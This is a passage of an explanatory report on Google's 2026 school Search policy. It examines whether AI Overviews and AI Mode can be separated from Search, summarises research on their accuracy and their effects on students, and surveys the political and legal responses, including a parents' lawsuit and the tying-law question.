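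2. Language models interpret the query. They help Google to recognise that the student wants an explanation and that the Dead Sea is a particular lake.
3. Google retrieves pages that might help and ranks them by relevance and reliability. If SafeSearch is on, it filters out explicit material. Google now has a list of links.
4. Google's systems decide what else to show, such as pictures, a knowledge panel or an AI Overview.
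5. If they select an AI Overview, the customised Gemini model writes one from the information available to it. It might explain that rivers carry minerals into the lake, that no river flows out, and that the water evaporates and leaves the minerals behind. It adds links to supporting pages.
6. Google puts the summary above the ranked links and sends the page to the student's browser.

Google could skip text generation after step 3. For a student account at a school that wanted no AI answers, step 4 would always exclude the AI Overview and step 5 would not run. The student would still get links that AI helped rank.

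AI Overviews depend on search results more than the reverse. The overviews may still have some influence on the results, because Google uses people's interactions with Search and its AI features to improve the underlying machine learning. That would be a reason to show AI Overviews to some users, but it would not require Google to show them to every child who uses Search.

AI Mode is harder to reduce to links, because the AI is involved earlier in the search and little of AI Mode would remain without the written answer. Google describes a technique called "query fan-out", in which the system runs several related searches at once and combines the results into one answer. For a question about the Dead Sea, it might search separately for the lake's rivers, its evaporation rate and how its salt content compares with the ocean's.

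However, a school version could leave out the AI Mode tab and the follow-up box that leads to it. In March 2025, AI Mode was an optional experiment that Google offered first to paying subscribers, and everyone else used Search without it.

Google's argument is stronger for features that rearrange the whole page. In December 2024, Google described a feature called "Organized with AI", which used generative AI to group search results into topics across the page and was then available only in the United States and in English. To remove it, Google would have to return to an ordinary ranked list rather than just delete a box at the top. Separation will get harder if more of Search works this way, and the "AI Search" slogan suggests that Google is moving in that direction.

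### The Web filter

When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, it also announced a Web filter that shows results without them. In May 2024, 9to5Google (2024) reported that the filter would work like the existing ones for images and videos. After a backlash against some early AI Overviews, Google added instructions for the filter to its help page, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

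Users soon noticed that selecting the filter adds the code "udm=14" to the address of the results page. A browser that adds this code to every search can go directly to the links, without the user first loading the ordinary page and clicking the filter.

The Web filter is the best evidence that Google can produce a results page without generated text. Google built the filter, which shows links from its own index without an AI Overview, and has offered it to the public since 2024.

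The filter would still make a poor school product in its current form. It removes knowledge panels and other useful features along with the AI, so a student who wants a map or a quick fact may have to leave the filter. A student can also return to the ordinary results with one click. Google explains on its help page how to select the filter but doesn't offer the address code as a setting for administrators, so a school that relied on the code would have no promise that it will keep working.

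For a proper school version, Google would need to let administrators lock the filter on, as they already can with SafeSearch. It would be better if Google kept the maps and knowledge panels and removed only the AI-generated text.

Google's explanations for not offering an off switch have not been very technical. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* reproduces Google's answer, which opens with the testing it did to learn where generative AI was most helpful and its goal of helping people find information. On the help page, Google writes that core features "cannot be turned off" and in the next sentence tells users how to get a page without AI Overviews, so "cannot" seems to mean that Google provides no setting.

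xFanatical, a software vendor that writes about blocking AI Mode, gives a more technical explanation. Google generates the answers on its own servers as part of the results page, so the admin console, which controls separate services, has nothing to switch off. This explains why an administrator can't solve the problem with the present console. It doesn't explain why Google couldn't add a setting, since Google makes both the console and the search engine.

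### Searches that produce no AI Overview

Many searches produce no AI Overview even when the user has done nothing to avoid one. Google says it shows an overview only when its systems determine that one would add to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. It tries to keep overviews off searches about highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. They may also be missing for breaking news, where a summary could quickly become wrong, and for uncommon or nonsensical searches that the web has little reliable information about.

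AI Mode also has exceptions. When a query suggests a risk of self-harm, Google aims to show links and existing search features where appropriate. In the early version of AI Mode, Google generally did the same when it had little confidence in the AI's answer.

Search therefore routinely leaves out the generated answer. In one respect, these exceptions are closer to what schools want than the Web filter is, because the page can keep its other features. It is also hard to argue that an ordinary results page is too dangerous for students when Google shows one for some of the most sensitive searches.

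But Google decides whether to show an AI Overview one query at a time. These decisions don't prove that Google has a control that would reliably suppress AI Overviews for a whole school, although that step is an obvious place to add one. They also don't show that links are equally useful for every search. Google thinks AI Overviews help most with complicated questions that might otherwise take several searches, so removing them would change Search most for those questions.

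### Limits by country, age and account

Google has previously limited AI Overviews by location. When the feature launched in 2024, it was available only to users in the United States searching in English, apart from volunteers in Search Labs. People elsewhere used Google Search without it. In December 2024, Google was still promising to extend AI Overviews to more users, languages and regions over time.

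By June 2026, Google listed them as available to all users across most of the world. France may be an exception, because the list names every other eurozone country but not France. However, the list also has an entry for "Eurozone", which could include France.

Google also used to decide whether to show AI Overviews partly by the user's age, which is close to what some schools want it to do now. In March 2025 it opened them to teenagers and stopped requiring people to sign in to see them.

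Google has since largely stopped treating children differently when it comes to AI in Search. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes a single Search experience for everyone under 18, with no age limit specific to AI. Google still adjusts Search for minors in other ways, such as turning SafeSearch on by default. It also sets age limits on the same Gemini models in other products, according to The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”*.

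Parents have much the same problem as schools, because no setting lets them keep Search's links without its AI answers. Family Link, Google's parental controls, lets a parent turn off the Gemini app for an eligible child. But eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reports that Google's published Search settings for children cover explicit results, recommendations, saved history and whether the child can search at all.

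The old limits show that Google could run Search with and without AI Overviews at the same time, but they are weaker evidence about 2027. When Google was introducing AI Overviews, the version without them was the existing search engine. Google may have changed a lot of the page since then, and it may not want to test and repair two versions for years, even if it was willing to do so for a few months during a launch.

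The Guided Learning pilot is more recent evidence. It brings coaching to Search "for student accounts", according to the announcement Schwartz quotes. To run it, Google has to recognise a student account, identify a homework request and generate the coaching. For a version of Search with no generated text, Google would still need to recognise the account but could skip the other two steps.

This makes it hard to accept that Google can offer only one kind of Search. It has chosen to build something different for students, presumably because it considers the extra work worthwhile. It could reasonably decide that a version without AI answers was not worth the work, but that would be a decision about priorities.

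### Removing the summary after the page loads

Some districts have removed AI Overviews without Google's help. Los Angeles blocked the AI features, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), and Fairfax County in Virginia built browser plug-ins that remove the summaries.

The headline of TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) makes a stronger claim, adding that Los Angeles schools "did it anyway". The schools did separate the AI Overview from the links on students' screens, which shows that the results page remains usable without it.

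Los Angeles may not have separated Search from its AI inside Google's systems. If a filter hides the summary after the page has loaded, Google has already generated the text and sent it to the laptop. Google has still paid for the computing, and the district has to find and hide the right part of the page. TechSpot notes that the Fairfax plug-ins depend on how Google structures its results pages, so a redesign could break them.

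A plug-in's ability to hide the summary is therefore weak evidence of what a supported product would cost Google. The plug-in may work on a district's laptops without handling every language and device that Google would have to test. But a plug-in that breaks isn't evidence that Google would struggle to do the same job, since Google controls the page and would know about a redesign in advance.

### The court ruling on separate products

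Google has also successfully argued in court that Search and AI Overviews are not separate products, according to Press Gazette. Two news publishers had accused it of tying, which in competition law means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. A tying claim requires two separate products.

Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that on 20 March 2026 the judge found that the publishers had "not established" separate products for the purposes of tying law. He dismissed the claims at an early stage and did not decide whether Google could technically remove an AI Overview from a results page. Companies often sell as one product things that they could technically supply separately, such as a car and its radio.

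Later accounts have confused this ruling with another. Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee who worked on education, told Carrillo that the judge in two recent cases had found Search and AI to be an integrated product. She appears to mean the suits by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, which the same judge, Amit Mehta, dismissed at the end of September. According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), however, Mehta dismissed them because the companies' claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google.

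Pizzo also argued that an off switch for schools would be "evidence that they can be separated". It would be, but the Web filter already provides similar evidence. Neither shows whether the litigation influenced Google's decision.

### What a supported version would involve

The remaining claim is that Google will not maintain Search without AI answers. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, accepts that Google's stated reason for offering Search and AI together is that they are integrated, but points out that this doesn't show a version without generative AI is technically impossible. TechRadar's reporter also expected a switch to show or hide AI Overviews to be fairly simple.

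I give these opinions limited weight on the engineering, because Ross is an educator and the TechRadar writer is a journalist. No independent engineer seems to have published an assessment of how hard the school version would be to build. Google's engineers could answer this, but the company's public case so far consists of an education executive's brief remarks and general descriptions of its products.

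On quality, Google can fairly say that some questions take longer to answer from a page of links. But its evidence that users prefer AI Overviews comes from its own research on people in general, and people can be satisfied with a search without learning anything. For a research task, a teacher may want students to run several searches and compare the results. Google accepts part of this point, since Guided Learning is meant to stop students from going directly to an answer. It also warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

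The safety argument for a single product is that Google can fix a problem once for everyone, while a little-used school version might get less attention and fall behind. But SafeSearch and the spam protections belong to Search as a whole, so Google could keep them running without AI Overviews. Students could still follow a link to a bad website, as they can now, but they would no longer risk getting a wrong or harmful answer from Google's AI.

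Cost is the hardest part to assess, because Google does not appear to have published any figures. A school version without AI-generated text should use less computing, but Google would have to design it, test it whenever Search changed, and help administrators when something went wrong. It would also have to check each new feature for generative AI. Since 2024, that would have included AI Overviews, "Organized with AI", AI Mode and, most recently, Guided Learning.

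Schools would also need a firmer guarantee than the Web filter gives the public. An occasional AI summary would be a nuisance to an adult using the filter, but New York City's school district would be breaking its own rules if a new feature showed one to every third grader.

This work looks manageable for a company that already runs the Web filter and is testing a special form of Search on student accounts. Google could find out by giving some of its pilot schools a links-only option alongside Guided Learning, then reporting what the option cost to run and how students fared with it.

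## What is known about how AI search answers affect students?

AI Overviews answer factual questions correctly about nine times in ten, and adults visit fewer websites when they see one. Researchers know much less about how the answers affect children's learning, because nearly all experiments on learning use chatbots or purpose-built tutors instead of search.

Grabenstein reports that in a Common Sense Media survey released in 2026, three quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 used AI summaries in search results. Since AI Overviews appear whether or not users want them, that figure mostly measures exposure. It doesn't measure how often children rely on the summaries or whether they use them for schoolwork.

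### Common Sense Media's tests

Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, Common Sense Media ran 2,624 test interactions with AI Overviews and AI Mode. It rated the two features an "Unacceptable" risk, its lowest rating. The testers posed as an 11-year-old whose parent managed the account and as a 15-year-old without active parental supervision. SafeSearch was on throughout, and every account was in the San Francisco Bay Area.

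The testers used family accounts, not managed school accounts. Google ran a single version of Search for everyone under 18 at the time, so a student signed in at school would probably have seen similar answers, but the testers didn't check this.

Testers uploaded 180 assignments to AI Mode, half math problem sets and half humanities essays, and got back complete work, ready to hand in, every time. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that AI Mode showed none of the reluctance that other Gemini products sometimes do. The test didn't cover AI Overviews, which can answer a worksheet question but may not write a whole essay.

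The largest group of tests, 652 prompts, was about mental health. Common Sense Media judged that 214 of the prompts it gave each feature were clear enough to call for a crisis hotline or a medical referral. It wanted to see one at least 95% of the time, a threshold it set partly by looking at how well human crisis lines perform. This is how often the replies included one:

| Subject of the prompts | Number of prompts | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
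|---|---|---|---|
| All clear disclosures | 214 for each feature | 58% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 104 | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 40 | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 30 for each feature | 63% | 77% |
| Mania | 32 | 11% | Not reported |

AI Overviews missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and about half of indirect ones. One tester wrote about no longer needing an email account and asked how their mother could get into it afterwards. The AI Overview explained the account settings. AI Mode did much better, giving a hotline or referral in 96% of cases, partly because it considers earlier searches. Common Sense Media concluded that Google already has safer technology and hasn't used it in AI Overviews.

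Some of the samples are small. On substance use, each feature was given 30 prompts, so the gap between 63% and 77% is only four replies (19 versus 23) and could easily be chance. The overall gap, based on 214 prompts for each feature, is much more reliable. Only 2 of the 60 replies on substance use suggested talking to a trusted adult, and some congratulated the user of a child's account on using cannabis.

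Some results were good. In response to about 500 prompts about crushes, loneliness and dependence on AI, both features generally made clear that they were software and pointed the user towards other people. They also handled gender stereotypes about jobs well.

Common Sense Media discloses that its testing institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates. Google saw a draft and could correct factual errors, but had no say over the findings or the rating.

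### What test queries can and cannot show

Google told Grabenstein that the tests used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike real searches, and that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses. It told Klein that assuming a mental health crisis from an ambiguous query could do harm. It also said its testing had found better answers.

The complaint about reproducing results carries less weight because the AI's answers vary. When Common Sense Media repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats produced answers that differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. Google could therefore run the same query and get a good answer without disproving the bad one. Google had also told Common Sense Media that it had changed how its features handled some of the prompts, which would make the original answers harder to reproduce.

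The argument about ambiguity is stronger. A question about passing on an email account might come from a suicidal teenager, or from one whose class is learning about digital wills. Common Sense Media replies that showing crisis information to someone who doesn't need it does no harm, and cites two research reviews. Both reviews examine what happens when researchers ask people about suicide, which is related to putting a hotline above search results but not the same.

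These percentages estimate how often Google fails when a child types a search of that kind, not what share of all children's searches go wrong. Estimating that share would also require knowing how often children type such searches, and Google publishes no safety figures by age.

Both figures matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one student search in 100,000 is an explicit statement about suicide. If AI Overviews miss 29% of these, they fail about three times in every million searches. Los Angeles has about 378,000 students, who would make more than a million searches a day if each made three. Even a failure this rare could then reach a child in that district every day.

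The objection that the queries were contrived matters little for homework, because a student who wants an essay written will upload the assignment on purpose, much as the testers did. The 180 results can't show how many students do this, but they show that AI Mode wasn't stopping them in early summer 2026. Common Sense Media recommended steering such students towards help with learning, similar to what Guided Learning is meant to do.

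There is also no comparison with a page of plain links, which is what schools are asking for. Some of the failures in the table were cases where Google generated no AI Overview and the child got only links, as would always happen in a links-only version of Search. That version would remove the harmful replies, but it wouldn't add a missing hotline unless Google's separate crisis box appeared, so it might help a child in crisis much less than the table suggests.

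### How accurate are AI Overviews?

The New York Times had the AI start-up Oumi search Google for the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that across 4,326 searches, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer Gemini model. At the February rate, if thirty students each looked up a different fact of that difficulty, about three would read a wrong answer. The mistakes can be small and hard to spot. One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum.

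Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores on a corrected version that Google built. This addresses the errors but not the difference from real searches, since most people's searches are easier than SimpleQA and some have no single right answer.

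Common Sense Media's results were close to Oumi's. On questions with known answers, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time and AI Mode 90% to 100%. Both did worse on questions with a false premise, which AI Mode corrected about 80% of the time and AI Overviews only about half the time. One AI Overview invented a $400 million settlement when asked about the outcome of a government case against TikTok that was still going on. A student who has misunderstood a lesson may well ask a question with a false premise, and would struggle to notice that the answer was invented.

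Students who check the source, as teachers usually tell them to, often couldn't confirm an AI overview's answer even when it was correct. Oumi found that the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October. Only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

In a larger study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, compared with about a third in Oumi's analysis. For 4.1% of all claims, the pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with each other, and for 7.0% they didn't address it.

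Oumi checked whether the passages Google linked to supported each claim, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of each cited page. Oumi's figure better reflects what a student would find by reading only the linked passages, and the 11% better reflects what a student would find by reading the full pages. SimpleQA's questions are also unusually hard. Both studies used AI models as judges, though Xu and colleagues' human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. Neither figure is an error rate, because an unsupported claim can still be true.

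Common Sense Media checked more than 2,100 citations in AI search answers and found that 29% led to Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites where no editor is responsible for the content. However, Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1 and found that those cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the ordinary first page of results. About 40% of the cited pages had no score, but the finding still gives schools reason to doubt that plain links are more reliable. The advantage of plain links is that students can see whose page it is before reading it.

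### Which searches produce a summary

Only 13.7% of Xu and colleagues' searches produced an AI Overview, but half of their searches were about sport. The rate was 39.9% for science searches and 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. It was 73.4% for questions beginning with "why" and 84.3% for those beginning with "how".

Schoolwork consists largely of "how" and "why" questions, so students probably see AI Overviews at a much higher rate than users overall. Children who haven't yet learned to search with keywords would see them most often, since they tend to type the teacher's question word for word.

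### Whether people still open the links

The Pew Research Center followed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. In this data, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, counted 68,879 different searches, of which about 18% produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without.

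The study was observational, so the searches that produce AI Overviews might be ones that need fewer clicks. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each search, and the differences remained. They collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the original searches, and Google might have added or dropped summaries by then.

A later experiment provides much stronger evidence that AI Overviews cause people to click on fewer results. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited people to install a browser extension and observed them for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. PPC Land reports a sample of 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. Another group used AI Mode, and *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher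 Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) describes early signs that it reduced visits to websites even more.

The experiment also comes closest to testing what schools want, because one side of the comparison was ordinary Google without the AI summaries. People who had the summaries did not rate their search quality higher or find information more easily, which counts against Google's claim that AI Overviews make people more satisfied. When people clicked through to a website, they spent as long there with or without an overview.

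Wikipedia, which many students depend on, has also lost readers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports a separate traffic study in which AI Overviews reduced visits to English-language Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

These people were all adults, except in the Wikipedia data, which covers readers of any age. Children may click less than adults because they trust the answer, or more because a teacher has asked for three sources. Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less learning. Someone who wants the boiling point of ethanol loses nothing by reading it at the top of the page. Clicking less is more likely to matter in a research assignment, where a teacher wants the student to read several accounts and decide between them.

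### Experiments on learning with AI answers

The experiments' results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

One recent experiment found that ordinary AI helped students. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and restricted the rest to sources such as Wikipedia and the library website. All the students then took a test without help, and another a week later.

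The students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher at first and 0.21 higher after a week. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI. The college paid for the research.

Most of the AI users asked the chatbot to explain things, and only 9% mainly had it do the writing. That 9% got higher marks on their first essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so this part of the comparison isn't randomised, and those who had it do the writing may differ in other ways.

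The setting also favoured AI. Proctors watched the students, who were paid partly according to their results and gained nothing by finishing early, but a thirteen-year-old doing homework late at night has good reason to rush. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined math practice outside the laboratory and found that unsupervised students now spend less time on the kinds of problem AI can solve, and remember less in later supervised tests. It inferred AI use from changes in students' behaviour, whereas the Middlebury study assigned students to use AI.

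The best-known evidence from schools comes from an experiment in math classes at a Turkish high school, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025. Some students practised with ordinary GPT-4 and others with a version that gave hints their teachers had designed. Students with unrestricted access later scored 17% worse on exams than those who had never used the tool, according to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site. Students who used the version with hints largely avoided this loss.

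These results are fairly consistent. AI helps when students use it to understand the material and does harm when it replaces their work, and younger students with less supervision are more tempted to let it do the work for them. Students could use AI Mode either way. An AI Overview is harder to classify because it offers only a short explanation.

The few studies that compare ordinary search with a chatbot don't show a clear advantage for search. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) compared students using ChatGPT, Google and an electronic textbook. On simpler tasks, the textbook group trailed at first but had caught up by the later test. On harder tasks, the groups did not differ significantly, though the textbook group remembered the most. A teacher could take this as an argument for using textbooks over either ChatGPT or Google.

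Even the studies that remove AI from Google don't compare Search with and without it. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people learned a practical life skill using either ChatGPT or Google, and those using Google added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI Overview. That comparison can show how using a chatbot differs from using links, but not how a page of links with an AI summary differs from the same page without one, which is the choice a school would face.

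### Trials of Guided Learning and other AI tutors

In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and the education organisation Fab AI describe their randomised trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms in Sierra Leone. The students were in grades 7 and 8 and aged 13 or over. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks, and the other half had their usual lessons.

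The classrooms with Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49, so it might be trivial or very large. Google registered its plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests, which makes the result more credible than most companies' research on their own products.

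Students using Guided Learning in Search will be in a very different position from those in the Sierra Leone trial. Teachers in the trial had up to six hours of training. They set the goal of each lesson and wrote the opening prompts, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion. Google and Fab AI attribute the gain to the whole arrangement and describe the teachers' part as essential. The comparison classrooms didn't get the tablets, the pair work or the new lesson structure, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of those changes.

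Students in the trial rarely tried to get around the coaching. Only 5.0% of conversations focused on getting a direct answer, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2.1% of its messages. That isn't surprising, since students had a teacher in the room and a partner sharing the screen. Common Sense Media later reported that when it tested the school version of Gemini in January 2026, Guided Learning would write full essays or complete homework if asked.

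The trial also found that students who were already good at math gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 SD for each SD that a student started ahead. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new classroom technology often widens gaps in achievement, and suspect that weak reading and inexperience with computers limited some students' gains.

An earlier British trial tested a Google model trained for teaching, whose methods Google has since built into Gemini. In the summer of 2025, 165 secondary school students got help by text chat on the math platform Eedi. Eedi, which ran the trial with Google DeepMind, reports that AI supervised by human tutors helped students more than human tutors alone did. The tutors read each AI message before the student saw it, which does not happen in Search.

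More evidence from schools is on the way. Eedi planned an American trial for 2026. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) registered a trial with science students in India in August. In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) randomly assigned students in Years 9 and 10, roughly ages 13 to 15, to revise science with or without the AI tutor Medly for four weeks. All three trials concern tutors that a school has chosen to use, not AI answers in search results.

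### The case for giving students access

Google calls its AI search features "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn". Part of its case is convenience, but some students could gain more than that. A student with dyslexia may read one short explanation but give up on ten web pages. A blind student using a screen reader has to listen through the menus and advertisements on each site. A student who has just arrived from Honduras could ask a question in Spanish and get an answer that draws on English pages.

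New York City's moratorium exempts assistive technology and tools for English learners, so the city evidently takes these students' needs seriously. The exemptions let students use the particular tools they need without requiring every third grader to have AI Overviews.

There is some evidence that AI can make reading material more useful. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) compared ordinary textbook chapters with Learn Your Way, a Google system that turns them into interactive, personalised lessons with built-in questions. The results suggested that students could learn well from the AI version and found it more engaging. The AI in Search doesn't adapt to the student this way, so a weak reader could find its summary harder than a page written for children.

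None of these experiments tested AI Overviews with disabled students or English learners, so the argument that the summaries help these students rests mainly on common sense. The lack of testing isn't a reason to dismiss it. A district that removes the summaries could ask its special education and language teachers what their students would lose, and check that other tools fill the gap.

The other argument is that students will meet AI answers anyway and should learn to use them where a teacher can help. In *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, Google accordingly pairs its trials with AI training for teachers. Torney, though a critic of the product, suggests a lesson in which students run the same search several times, compare the answers and discuss why they differ. The lesson would teach them something useful about AI in about twenty minutes, but a school that had lost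 Google Search could run it only from a teacher's account.

That lesson suits some ages better than others. Common Sense Media advises elementary schools not to let children use Google for research at all, and to use databases that school librarians have checked instead. An elementary school that follows this advice would lose little if Search became unavailable in early 2027. A high school would lose much more, because its students need to search widely and will soon be doing so unsupervised.

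## What did politicians say, and could the law make Google offer Search without AI?

Within hours of the announcement, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power against schools. By early December 2026, nearly 40 members of Congress had asked federal agencies to investigate, and a group of parents had sued. But the monopoly charge is weaker in court than it sounds, because competition law protects rivalry between companies, and the districts with moratoriums don't want students using generative AI from any company. No legal route is likely to force Google to offer Search without AI before early 2027.

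### Posts on the day of the announcement

Mamdani wrote on X that Google was trying to use its "monopoly power to force AI into our public schools" (Gould, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, 2026). He had announced New York City's moratorium two months earlier, so he was also defending his own policy. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) dates the post to Wednesday 4 November, but CBS News was already reporting his criticism on Tuesday afternoon.

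Lina Khan also criticised the policy on X, according to Rogelberg. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, until January 2025, and later helped lead Mamdani's transition team. Her views on competition law are still influential, but she can no longer enforce it.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont objected that schools rejecting AI would lose Search. The Dispute Index's *Is Google forcing AI on schools through its Search policy?* (2026) contrasts this with Google's claim that its new controls give schools more choice. Both claims are accurate, because administrators can now turn Search off, which they never could before, but they still can't choose Search without AI, the option Sanders and Mamdani want.

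No elected official appears to have defended the policy in public, so the case for it comes almost entirely from Google.

### Letters, a hearing and the FTC's reply

On 28 October, six days before Google announced the Search policy, two senators asked the company to explain its research as part of an inquiry into AI in schools, according to Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*. The senators were Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Their inquiry shows that concern about AI in schools crosses party lines, but it isn't evidence of what Republicans think of the Search policy, because it came before the announcement.

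Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 9 November. He said the policy put schools in an "impossible position", as CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reports. He urged Google to let schools disable AI on student accounts without losing Search. EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026) adds that he asked for Google's research on the safety of its AI features and their effects on students' mental health.

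The largest group wrote on 1 December, when Democratic Representatives Becca Balint of Vermont, Greg Casar of Texas and Pramila Jayapal of Washington led nearly 40 members of Congress in a letter to the Justice Department and the FTC. According to Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026), they asked the Justice Department to find out whether Google "is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products", and the FTC to look for unfair or deceptive practices and data privacy violations.

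The three also wrote to Pichai, demanding that students get Search "without requiring AI capability" and asking what data Google's education tools collect. Newly elected members who had not yet taken their seats sent Google a separate letter, according to Casar's press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

None of these letters requires Google to do anything. Members of Congress can ask questions, but they need a committee subpoena to compel an answer.

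The FTC's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, responded the same day, telling senators that the agency was taking Google's use of AI in schools "very, very seriously". He would not say whether it had opened an investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026).

New York City Council speaker Julie Menin and council member Shekar Krishnan wrote to Google and promised an oversight hearing. At a committee meeting on 13 November, Los Angeles school board member Kelly Gonez called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage," Merod reports.

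State attorneys general can enforce competition law themselves, and dozens sued Google over its search business in 2020, but as of early December none appears to have announced a case or investigation over the school policy.

### What the parents' lawsuit asks for

On 1 December, eight parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are suing for themselves and 11 children and want to represent American students and parents generally. They ask for no money. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that they mainly want the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products.

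If the court won't remove Gemini altogether, the parents suing Google would accept 11 alternatives, according to *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026). Two of them match what schools want: an off switch for the AI features in Search, and a ban on making Search depend on accepting AI.

Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the parents' legal teams, accuses Google of using its monopoly position to coerce schools. Faisal lists some of the complaint's ten claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, invasion of privacy and violation of a California law on companion chatbots. None of the listed claims comes from competition law. The parents would mostly have to prove that the AI is dangerous or intrusive, and could win without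 proving that Google has a monopoly.

The parents also bring a claim under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue over violations of their constitutional rights. They argue that Google has interfered with their right to direct their children's upbringing. Section 1983 normally applies to people acting with government authority, such as police officers and public school officials. Google is a private company, so the parents would have to show that it acted closely enough with public schools for the law to apply. Google could reply that a school's administrator, a public employee, decides whether to turn its products on, and making everything off by default strengthens that argument.

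Google told ABC News that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms" and would review the claims.

EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a separate suit, filed on 4 November on behalf of a girl who began using AI Mode heavily on a school Chromebook at age 13. Her lawyers allege that AI Mode caused her severe psychological harm and never alerted her school or parents. If courts held Google liable for AI Mode's conversations with children, the company would have a strong financial reason to offer schools a version of Search without it. Such a ruling would take years, and the allegations are still untested.

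### Would a tying claim succeed?

The politicians accused Google of two different monopolies. Krishnan wrote that Google has a monopoly on education tools in the classroom, while the House members' letter concerns search. Mamdani didn't specify which monopoly he meant. Only the search accusation is backed by a court ruling. It also fits the facts better, because Google is withholding Search, but not Docs or Classroom, from schools that refuse AI.

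The nearest legal label for this is tying. *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) concerned Microsoft's decision to build its Internet Explorer browser into Windows. The appeals court in that case set out what someone alleging a tie has to prove:

1. The two things are separate products.
2. The seller has market power in the first product.
3. Customers have no choice but to take the second product from the same seller.
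4. The arrangement closes off a substantial amount of business to rivals that sell the second product.

For schools, the first product would be Google's search results and the second its AI answers.

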